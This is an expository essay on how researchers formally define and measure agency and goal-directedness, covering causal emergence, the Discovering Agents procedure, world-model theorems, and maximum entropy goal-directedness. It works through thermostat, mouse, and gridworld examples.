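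In the thermostat, neither the room's state nor the heater's state alone gives any information about whether the heater will be right for the room at the next step, but whether it is right now predicts this perfectly. Ψ is therefore 1 bit, and the heater's being right for the room is an emergent feature. Although this is the feature that should matter in a controller, the thermostat with its wires reversed also scores 1 bit, and so does the third pair of coins, which nobody would call an agent.

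The result also depends on which parts the observer chooses. If an observer takes "room" and "right" as the parts, "right" is no longer a feature of the whole, and its Ψ falls to 0. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, accept this kind of dependence and call it a feature of the theory, because a theory about parts and wholes should give different answers for different parts. That is a fair defence of a theory of emergence, but it means that someone has to choose the parts before Ψ can be used to test for agents.

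### Rival definitions of redundancy

The decomposition has three equations and four unknowns, so researchers must define one of the unknowns separately, usually redundancy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus. No definition can have every property researchers want, because some of those properties contradict one another.

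The thermostat is a standard problem case for measuring synergy. The room and heater are independent, each carries 1 bit of information about the next joint state, and together they carry 2 bits. Two natural rules for redundancy lead to different conclusions about whether there is any synergy.

| Rule | Redundancy | Unique to room | Unique to heater | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| redundancy is the smaller of the two sources' information | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
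| independent sources share nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Critics of Williams and Beer's original definition pointed to this case because the definition also assigns 1 bit of redundancy to two independent sources.

*Reconciling emergences* doesn't choose a rule and requires only that it have certain properties. One is that grouping the target's states can't create synergy. Whether the heater is right at the next step is a grouping of the next joint states, and the room and heater carry 1 bit of pure synergy about it. They must therefore carry at least 1 bit of synergy about the full next state, which excludes the second rule. So the shortcut's positive result for the thermostat is independent of the definition only among definitions that already assign synergy to the thermostat.

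Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the theory does not specify the parts, the target, the timescale or the measure of redundancy. They also note that the first rule gives the highest redundancy of any valid measure. For fixed data, more redundancy means more synergy, so this popular rule is the most favorable to claims of emergence.

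### Fifty thousand episodes

Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, made the most extensive attempt so far to apply this measure to policies trained by reinforcement learning. They used six simulated environments, from balancing a pole to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In each one, they trained two kinds of network, one with memory and one without, using two learning algorithms and ten random seeds. (The second algorithm was Soft Actor-Critic, or Deep Q-Network where actions were discrete, and the first was always Proximal Policy Optimization.) Each run lasted a million steps. At intervals, they froze the policy and recorded ten test episodes, for a total of

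6 × 2 × 2 × 10 × 21 × 10 = 50,400 episodes

where 21 is the number of checkpoints per run. That implies a checkpoint every 50,000 steps, although the paper gives the interval as 5,000.

The system they measured was a layer of 64 units between the part of the network that processes observations and the part that picks actions. They transformed each unit's activations to resemble a normal distribution and calculated the mutual information between every pair of units one step apart. For two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ, this is

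I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

in nats. The paper misprints the formula as −(1 − ρ²)/2, which would give an impossible −0.375 for a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.14. Pigozzi and Levin then split the layer in two where the links were weakest, averaged the activations in each half, and added up the downward causation and causal decoupling between the two averages.

They tested whether this quantity changed with reward by describing its course over training with features such as trend, spread and number of peaks, then reducing these features to a point in a plane. They used a linear model to find the direction in the plane in which reward increased. The global alignment score is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the path from start to finish, so 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite direction. The local score is the average of the cosine over single steps.

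| Environment | Global alignment | Local alignment |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pendulum | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Ant | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Walker2D | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Crafter | −0.95 | 0.00 |

The global scores were significantly higher than those of random projections, and neither the algorithm nor the type of network made a significant difference. But the global scores did not differ significantly from those of standard measures of the same layer, such as entropy, autocorrelation and the size of the activations, so the alignment isn't specific to causal emergence. A high score also doesn't mean that causal emergence rose during training, since the path runs through a plane of several features. Pigozzi and Levin suggest that the negative score in Crafter may reflect more early exploration, but they did not test this explanation.

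The prediction results are better evidence. In all six environments, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) given only the first fifth of each run predicted the final reward more accurately from causal emergence than from the best single standard measure. All the standard measures together predicted it better than causal emergence did in four environments, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding causal emergence to them improved the prediction in three environments and did not worsen it in the other three. Causal emergence seems to carry some information that the standard measures lack, though much of its advantage disappears once they are combined. Each environment has only 40 runs, from two algorithms and two types of network. If the forest pooled these runs, a measure could have predicted part of the reward just because it differed between the algorithms.

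These numbers depend on several choices made in applying the theory. Pigozzi and Levin picked the layer because it was small, varied and available in every environment. The Gaussian formula measures only correlations, so it gives 0 for the third pair of coins, where all the information is synergy. Even after the transformation, 28.53% of units failed a test of normality. Averaging each half replaces 64 units with two numbers, which reintroduces the coarse-graining that the theory was meant to avoid. Pigozzi and Levin used a lag of one step and reported no results for other lags, layers or splits. They also didn't name their rule for redundancy.

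### Watching and acting

Pigozzi and Levin found that causal emergence correlates with learning, but they say they can't tell whether it drives learning. For a test of agency, the more basic gap is that they measured only policies in training and compared none of them with a system that learns without acting.

Causal emergence measured from a network's activations can't show whether the network is controlling its environment. Suppose someone records everything a trained policy observes in an episode and then plays the recording back to the same network. Its actions no longer affect anything, but it receives the same observations, so its activations and causal emergence are the same. In the networks without memory, the layer's present state can influence its next state only through the world. The score may therefore depend as much on the motion of a pendulum, for example, as on the network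 that controls it.

Work on language models has used better controls. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) measured synergy between pairs of attention heads, components that let a model combine information from different places in a text. Synergy dominated in the middle layers. Saved copies of one model, Pythia-1B, from throughout its training show that this pattern was absent at the start and appeared gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems much more than adding noise to random heads or the most redundant ones. This intervention links synergy to ability, but a model can be good at mathematics without pursuing goals of its own. Measuring synergy also required choices. The researchers treated the heads as the parts, one piece of text as the time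 step, and the overall size of a head's output as its state, and they used Williams and Beer's disputed definition of redundancy.

Synergy and success also do not always occur together. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which groups of ten language model agents each proposed a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Groups without further instructions showed strong synergy but little coordination. Across groups, synergy and redundancy together predicted success, but neither did alone.

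A control experiment for agency could compare two networks of the same design: a policy that learns to act for reward, and a predictor that learns only to predict the next observation in recordings of the policy. If causal emergence changes in the same way in both networks and forecasts the predictor's final accuracy as well as the policy's final reward, it is tracking learning in general.

The experimenter would also have to set the layer's activations directly and measure the effects, because *Reconciling emergences* allows a causal reading only under interventions or when nothing relevant goes unmeasured. During playback, changing the activations of a network without memory has no effect on its next state, so the score would drop to 0. In a live episode, the change could affect the action and, through it, the next observation. An untrained network connected to the same motors would also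 pass this test, so the score would have to be clearly higher for a trained policy than for an untrained one or a fixed sequence of actions. A policy trained to crash the lander should score about as high as one trained to land it, since both pursue a goal. The experimenter would need to fix the layer, lag, split and redundancy rule before looking at the results, then repeat the comparison with other choices.

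## Agents as systems that adapt when their influence changes

An experimenter can change what a network's actions do instead of changing something inside the network. A firm that wants a profit will set a different price once it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that happens to block a pipe stays the same size when someone fits a wider pipe. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. It also gives a procedure for finding such systems by experiment.

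### A mouse on ice

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only with probability p = 0.75. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Moving the cheese so that q is 0.1 reverses these numbers, and so does changing the ice so that p is 0.25. A mouse that knows about either change will go left.

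The causal model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice D, its position X, and U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its causes. D's mechanism is the mouse's decision rule, X's is p, and U's is q. Picking the mouse up and putting it on the left changes X in one trial, whereas changing the ice changes p in every trial, which gives the mouse a chance to learn about the change.

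The procedure has three steps:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, vary one of them, and draw an arrow if the other responds. Do this for every pair, mechanisms included. For the mouse, this gives arrows from D to X and from X to U, and arrows from both p and q to the decision rule.
2. Check which arrows between mechanisms are "terminal", meaning that they show what the mouse wants for its own sake. The mouse ignores q if its choice no longer affects where it ends up, so it must respond to q because of what its choice brings about. Nothing else in the model depends on the cheese, so the mouse can't want the cheese as a means to something else. The arrow from q is therefore terminal. The arrow from p isn't, because the mouse stops caring about the ice once its position has no effect on whether it gets the cheese.
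3. Call a variable a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The mouse therefore chooses D for the sake of U, and X is only a means. Whoever built the model had to include the cheese in it, but did not have to propose the cheese as a goal beforehand.

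Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right decisions and utilities under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change of mechanism. Another is that only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal arrows pointing to them, which is close to assuming that only agents adapt in this way. The theorem therefore guarantees that the procedure finds any ideal agents, but it is weaker evidence that everything the procedure finds is an agent. The procedure can also miscount agents, because it merges a person and a robot into a single agent if they share one utility.

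### Swapping the heater for a cooler

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat by replacing its heater with a unit that cools. In the four-state example, the room would become cold if the unit was on and warm if it was off. The device still turns the unit on after the room has been cold, so a cold room with the unit on stays cold forever. Because the device hasn't adapted, it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the switch the other way round. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

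If agents are systems that adapt when their influence changes, then a bottle cap together with the people who designed it is an agent. Two identical rocks could each block a pipe, one because it rolled there and the other because a plumber chose it. Only the second rock is part of a system that would have adapted if the pipe had been wider. This distinction seems right, because the goal was the plumber's, but it means that nobody can tell whether a rock is part of an agent by studying the rock alone.

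### When training stops

Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but generally not the learned policy, because it is frozen after training. If the scoring in Go were reversed so that the player with less territory won, training a new network should produce one that gives territory away, while KataGo's frozen network would keep taking territory and lose.

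"Discovering Agents" admits that considering how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but argues that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This is convincing for thermostats, but it doesn't help much with a finished network, because the policy may not pursue what the training process was selecting for. For the agent that kept going to the coin's old spot, the definition correctly connects the training process with the coin, because a different reward would have produced a different policy, but the frozen policy wasn't pursuing the coin.

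A stronger objection is that a network with frozen weights may still adapt within its context. Suppose a language model agent has two search tools, and one of them starts to return errors. The agent reads the errors and switches to the other tool without any change to its weights. Such adaptation is useful in general because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains, past transitions help a policy identify how an unknown environment works, even if the policy can already observe the environment's full state.

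The agent's policy has not changed if "policy" means the rule that maps the whole context to the next action, but it has changed if "policy" means the rule that maps the user's latest request to the next action, because the errors now in the context affect how the agent responds to that request.

One of Kenton and colleagues' examples supports the second reading. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines and receives a payoff, and its choice in round two depends on what happened in round one. Kenton and colleagues treat each round as a separate game and find an arrow from the mechanism of the payoff to the mechanism of the choice, which makes the algorithm an agent. But the algorithm's code is normally as fixed as the weights of a frozen network, and only its record of past payoffs changes between rounds. A language model that keeps its context from one task to the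 next also has such a record, so it should count as an agent to the extent that it adapts. It should not count as one if someone clears the context after every task and treats each task as a round.

Even a thermostat could adapt like this with one bit of memory. It would record whether the room last became warm or cold after the unit was on, and reverse its rule if the unit turned out to cool the room. This device could more plausibly be described as trying to warm the room than an ordinary thermostat could, although its program never changes either.

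The claim that frozen policies are not agents holds for policies that carry nothing over from one round to the next, but it is too strong for policies that do carry something over. Whether language models adapt or only follow fixed habits is an empirical question. A model trained on thousands of tool failures may have learned "after an error, try the other tool" as a fixed rule, much like the thermostat's. A good test would therefore change the effects of actions in ways that training didn't cover.

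### The choice of variables

The procedure starts from a list of variables, and Kenton and colleagues write that choosing them "represents a frame in which to model the system". In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, they say the procedure discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

Whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility can depend on which other variables the model includes. The paper illustrates this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its reading is correct. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is the utility. If it leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out the reading instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. None of these models is wrong, since someone designed the blueprint to get a certain thermometer and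 wanted the thermometer in order to get correct readings.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor uses those predictions to choose actions. The procedure finds two agents, because the critic's objective is accurate prediction and the actor's is high predicted reward. A coarser model that leaves out the critic has one agent, whose objective is reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this coarser model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. The difference matters for safety because a standard single-agent analysis, applied to the detailed model, suggests that neither component has an incentive to manipulate the state of the world, while the combined agent clearly does.

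*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a graded measure instead of a yes-or-no verdict. It objects that the procedure finds an agent in a model with mechanism variables but not in essentially the same model without them. One could reply that a model without mechanism variables leaves out the experiments that matter, such as changing the ice, but someone still has to decide which experiments to include.

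Kenton and colleagues advise, among other things, that it should be clear how to measure and set each variable, and that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. This advice doesn't exclude the odd description of the thermostat by "room" and "right", because all four combinations of these two variables are possible and an experimenter can set either one.

In this description, the heater experiment gives reversed results. Originally, "right" changes at every step. If someone installs a cooler and leaves the switch alone, "right" stays constant, so its rule seems to have adapted. If a designer also rewires the switch to suit the cooler, "right" changes at every step, as it did originally, so nothing seems to have adapted. The check for terminal arrows may reject the false adaptation, but it can't detect the real one in this experiment because there is no arrow to check.

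### What an adaptive system must know

A system can only adapt well to a change if it has some knowledge of how the world works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this for an agent that makes one decision and receives a known utility. An experimenter changes the environment by intervening on its variables, or by choosing among such interventions at random, and tells the agent what the change is. If the agent decides optimally after every such change, then in almost all environments its decisions determine the complete causal model of the variables that affect the utility, including those the agent never observes.

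The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether an unseen room is warm or cold, and 0 otherwise. The room is warm with probability r, which the experimenter doesn't know. She announces that she will make the room cold with probability m and otherwise leave it alone. The room is then warm with probability (1 − m)r, so the agent should switch from "warm" to "cold" when this falls to ½. If it switches at m = 0.375, then r = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Repeating this with the heater switched on, and again with it switched off, shows how much the heater affects the room.

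For slightly suboptimal agents, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit weak causal links. The result depends on the strong assumptions that the agent can cope with interventions on all the environment's variables and that its decision does not affect the environment, as in diagnosis or classification. Richens and Everitt expect that the second assumption could be dropped.

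Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that do act on their environment. Here the policy takes a goal as an instruction, along with the history so far, and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another. Suppose that for every such goal, the policy's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then one can use the policy to estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

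√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.09 when n = 51 and at most 0.03 when n = 501.

The estimate comes from either-or goals. In one such goal, a policy uses its first action to bet either that at most r of 20 attempts to send the mouse right will succeed or that more than r will. It then makes the attempts, and achieves the goal if it wins the bet. On ice with p = 0.75, the chance of at most 14 successes is 38%, and the chance of at most 15 is 59%. A good policy therefore changes its bet when r reaches 15, which gives 15/20, or 0.75, as the estimate of p.

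Richens and colleagues prove that no such method can work for an agent that is good only at goals it can reach in a single step, because its policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. They were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

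*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that choose at random, provided δ is below ½, and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states. After its opening bet, the agent can act at random and achieve the goal without ever finding out, so only the bet reveals what it knows. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the hidden dynamics.

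All of these theorems apply to fixed functions, so they cover frozen networks. They show what a policy encodes about the world, but the goal must be supplied separately. Richens and Everitt assume a known utility, and Richens and colleagues give the goal as an instruction. Richens and colleagues compare their result with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a world model, whereas they infer the world model from a policy and its goals. A policy that follows instructions well enough contains the same model whether its user asks for a warm room or a cold one. They add that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but doesn't settle whether the agent uses it to plan.

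### Three classes of information processing

Kagan and colleagues also make adaptation a condition for agency, but without asking what the system is adapting to. They sort systems into three classes by how the output R depends on the input I, with some noise ε:

Class I: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

Class III: R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)] + ε(t), where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t))

A Class I system has no memory and only scales its input by a factor α that doesn't depend on the input, so one can work out the input from the output, apart from the noise. A Class II system applies a fixed transformation T, which can discard information and use memory. In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes according to a rule G that depends on the system's own output. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

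The paper puts thermostats in Class I. This is correct for the four-state thermostat, because "on" always means that the room was cold. It is incorrect for a thermostat that measures temperature in degrees, because 12 and 15 degrees both turn the heater on and the output doesn't show which it was. The "thermostatic switch" in the paper's simulation avoids this problem because it is a timer that changes state on a fixed schedule, regardless of its input.

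A frozen feed-forward network, such as KataGo's when run without search, falls between the first two classes. It has no memory, as in Class I, but it discards information, as in Class II, because many positions lead to the same move. Either way, it can't be an agent by this standard. A network that keeps updating its weights as it acts is in Class III.

A thermostat also meets Kagan and colleagues' condition if its contacts wear a little each time they close, so that it switches at a lower and lower temperature. Its own past output changes its rule, although the change serves no purpose. Kagan and colleagues can accept this, but it shows how weak their condition is. Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes the worn thermostat, because the contacts would wear in the same way if the thermostat controlled a cooler instead of a heater.

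| System | Adapts if its actions have different effects? | Class |
|---|---|---|
| four-state thermostat | no | I |
| thermostat with wearing contacts | no | III |
| frozen go network | no | I or II |
| go network still in training | yes | III |
| language model, with its context as input | no | I or II |
| language model, with its context as part of its rule | to some extent | III |

The last two rows describe the same model. If Tₜ stands for the weights and the context together, each output changes it, as the equation for Class III requires, but if Tₜ stands for the weights alone, it never changes. The same choice arises for recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from step to step. Kagan and colleagues list them in Class III, but a recurrent network with frozen weights has a fixed rule and a memory, so it fits their description of Class II.

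The measurements don't fully separate memory from a changing rule. The experimenter drives a device with a repeating signal and plots its output against its input. A loop in the plot indicates memory, and a loop that drifts over time indicates adaptation. But a slowly fading memory also makes the loop drift until it settles, so the experimenter has to decide how long to wait before recording.

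## Goals as the best prediction of behaviour

To test whether a system adapts, an experimenter has to change the effects of its actions and sometimes retrain it. People attribute goals with much less effort. They watch a dog scratch at a closed door, suppose that it wants to go out, and predict what it will do when the door opens. Dennett's intentional stance turns this habit into an account of what it means to have a goal, and several groups of researchers have formalised it mathematically. They all acknowledge that their results are relative to an observer, but they differ in how much they leave the observer to decide.

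### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. Taking the physical stance means predicting from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. Taking the design stance means assuming that the thing works as its makers intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as rational. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy those wants if the beliefs were true.

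For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. A thrown stone doesn't qualify, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, and Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

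Dennett gave no formula for deciding such cases. Deciding them would require knowing how to score a prediction, what to compare it with, and which goals to try.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations of a record of inputs and outputs. A device responds to its inputs by some rule. An agent chooses the actions that best serve some utility function, apart from occasional mistakes. Let M_d be the probability of the recorded outputs averaged over all the devices under consideration, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand, and let M_g be the same average over goals. If "device" and "agent" start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

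P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

One experiment applied this to an object that moves in four directions through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly ahead (a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons). There are 4 × 6 = 24 such situations, each with four possible next moves, so there are 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, deterministic devices. An agent takes a shortest route to one of the balloons but makes a wrong move with probability ε. The calculation averages over all values of ε.

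The table gives −ln of each path's probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| What the object did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| took 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
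| headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Most of these results match what people would say. The detour to the blue balloon still counts as goal-directed because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. The random path is classified as a device with probability 0.92, but this means little because assigning each move a probability of ¼ would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than either explanation.

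For the path with two destinations, the researchers used a prior that lets an agent change its goal, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. If the goal has to stay the same, the agent explanation scores 92.14 and the test classifies the object as a device instead of an agent.

The result also depends on the even starting odds. The straight path to the magenta balloon favours "agent" by a factor of about 940, so an observer who initially thought devices were a thousand times as common as agents would end up undecided.

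The thermostat example shows how much the list of candidate goals can matter. Suppose the heater turned on after each of 10 cold readings and off after each of 10 warm ones. By the same formulas, the explanation that it is a device with unknown habits gives the cold half of this record a probability of 1/11 and the warm half another 1/11, or 1/121 for the whole record. If the only candidate goal is a warm room, turning on was the right choice all ten times and turning off was the wrong choice all ten times. The agent explanation then gives the record a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million, which is about 32,000 times lower than the device explanation gives it.

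We can add a second candidate, the goal of changing the room's temperature, and treat it as just as likely as the first. The heater's action was right for this goal every time, so the probability rises to about 1/42, and the evidence favours "agent" by almost 3 to 1.

### How far a universal prior removes the observer

The observer could include every device that a computer program can describe, rather than list devices by hand. The only choice left would be the programming language. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, a prior that goes back to Ray Solomonoff. If the system follows a computable rule, the mixture soon predicts the system almost as well as the rule does. The total shortfall is at most the length in bits of the rule's program, however long the record gets.

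Unfortunately, this also weakens the contrast between agents and devices. Some of the programs contain an interpreter for goals, which reads a utility function, works out the best action and outputs it. Such a program counts as a device, though it behaves exactly like an agent. If the interpreter takes c bits, every agent description of ℓ bits has a counterpart among the devices with at most about ℓ + c bits, so

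M_d ≥ 2^−c × M_g

The odds in favour of "agent" can therefore never exceed 2^c to 1. This limit stays the same however many observations are made, whereas enough data would normally outweigh any prior. The limit also depends on the language: if planning is a basic instruction, c is close to zero and no behaviour can be strong evidence of an agent. If the prior over goals is also universal, a similar limit applies to evidence for a deterministic device, because one possible goal is to do exactly what that device does.

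Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a speed prior, which also penalizes programs for the time they take to run. Planning is slow, so a device that contains a planner gets much less prior weight. But the agent explanation is not penalized for the time its planning takes, so the test may then classify everything as an agent. To compensate, they propose weighting a goal of ℓ bits by, for example, 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ.

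Counting time fits Dennett's account, in which the intentional stance is useful because it saves work. But nothing in the system determines how large the handicap for agents should be. Orseau and colleagues accept this, calling their result a subjective probability and saying that the prior could also depend on the observer's computing power and knowledge of the world.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

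*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. MEG does not compare the goal with a rival mechanism.

This requires a prediction of what something with that goal would do. An agent can be more or less competent, so there is one prediction for each level of expected utility that a policy could reach. It is the most random policy that reaches that level, since any other would add assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision d in situation s, these policies have the form

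π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

where U is the utility and the sum runs over all the options d′. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the best option becomes certain. If there are n options, then

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where the average is over what the real policy does. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms and lets the utility include what comes later.

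In the paper's main example, a mouse smells whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes toward it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The prediction matches the mouse when β = ln 2, which gives

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score measures how much evidence each trial gives that the mouse is after the cheese rather than moving at random. At 0.19 nats per trial, 36 trials would typically favour the cheese hypothesis by about a thousand to one. Decisions with more options can provide more evidence, up to ln 362 ≈ 5.9 nats for a single move by the go network.

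Multiplying the utility by 2 doesn't change the score, because the best β is then half as large. This is an advantage over a common shortcut in inverse reinforcement learning, which in effect fixes β at 1. With the shortcut, the average log-probability for a perfect mouse would rise from −0.13 to −0.018 if someone set the value of the cheese to 2 instead of 1.

Multiplying by −1 doesn't change the score either. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, much as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed signs. MacDermott and colleagues mention the simple remedy of making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than chance.

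### Means that look like ends

When nobody knows the utility function, an observer can choose some target variables and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. In the mouse and cheese example, there are effectively three utility functions, because the mouse can prefer to have the cheese, prefer not to have it, or not care.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's score for one target is at least as high as its score for a second target that it affects only through the first. Suppose a heater affects the water pipes only through the room's temperature, so that once the temperature is known, the heater's setting gives no further information about whether the pipes freeze. Then the heater's score for the temperature is at least as high as its score for the pipes.

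The proof starts with any utility function over the pipes and assigns each temperature the average utility of its effects on them. Every policy then has the same expected utility as before. A goal about the temperature can therefore yield any prediction that a goal about the pipes can, so the best prediction from a temperature goal is at least as good as the best from a pipe goal.

The theorem implies that if an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, then an agent that pursues something next week must also appear to pursue something tomorrow, so an observer needn't wait a week to find evidence of it. But it also means that a high MEG score doesn't show whether a variable is an end or only a means. MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate targets pseudo-terminal goals. Kenton and colleagues' procedure distinguishes the mouse's position from the cheese by cutting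 the link between the two, but MEG has no such step.

### The thermostat, with and without its starting point

Suppose the room in the four-state example is equally likely to start cold or warm. The final temperature is the temperature after the heater responds. The score depends heavily on whether the targets include the starting temperature.

| Heater | Target: final temperature | Targets: starting and final temperature |
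|---|---|---|
| working thermostat | 0 | 0.69 |
| thermostat with its wires reversed | 0 | 0.69 |
| stuck on | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| controlled by a coin toss | 0 | 0 |

If a goal depends only on the final temperature, an agent that wants warmth should turn the heater on whatever the starting temperature. The working thermostat turns it on half the time, so no goal of this kind predicts the thermostat's behaviour better than chance. The broken heater behaves exactly like an agent that always wants warmth.

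If the starting temperature is among the targets, we can describe the goal of changing the temperature, which predicts the working thermostat perfectly. The definition allows this, and MacDermott and colleagues give the example of an instruction-following agent, whose goal we can describe only if the targets include the instruction. But every heater with a fixed rule then gets the maximum score, because the candidate goals include a reward for doing exactly what it does.

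This is a small case of a limit that MacDermott and colleagues state. Every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score when the target is its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would be uninformative. The measure should be more useful when many different actions lead to the same target outcome. For example, if the target is the winner of a game of Go, a utility function can't reward each of the program's moves separately. The score may also be misleadingly low if an observer leaves out the variable that a system's goal is about, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the system has no goal.

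The scores also depend on the situations the system encounters. When the final temperature is the only target, the working thermostat scores 0 if the room starts cold half the time, 0.37 if it starts cold 90% of the time, and 0.69 if it always starts cold. In a longer task, two almost identical policies can get very different scores, because one different move at the start may take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might help to separate real goals from ones that only fit the usual conditions, as with the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place.

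### Walking near a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues also tested MEG on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind carries it one square further up than its chosen move would. It receives 10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. The researchers calculated scores for the true reward and also trained a small neural network to find the utility function over positions that best predicted each policy.

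| Policy | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| optimal, goal of one square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| optimal, goal of two squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| optimal, goal of three squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| optimal, goal of four squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

An ε-greedy policy takes a random action with probability ε and the best one otherwise. As the policies became more random, both scores fell almost to 0. Widening the goal mostly lowered the score for the true reward, although it rose slightly between three squares and four. More policies do well when the goal is wider, so success is weaker evidence of trying. The other score stayed high because the optimal policy keeps heading for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares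 predicts it better than the true reward does.

In the top row, the search over functions of position reached only 34.3 on average. The best score over all such functions should be at least 37.8, because the true reward is itself a function of position. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck and that its result is only a lower bound.

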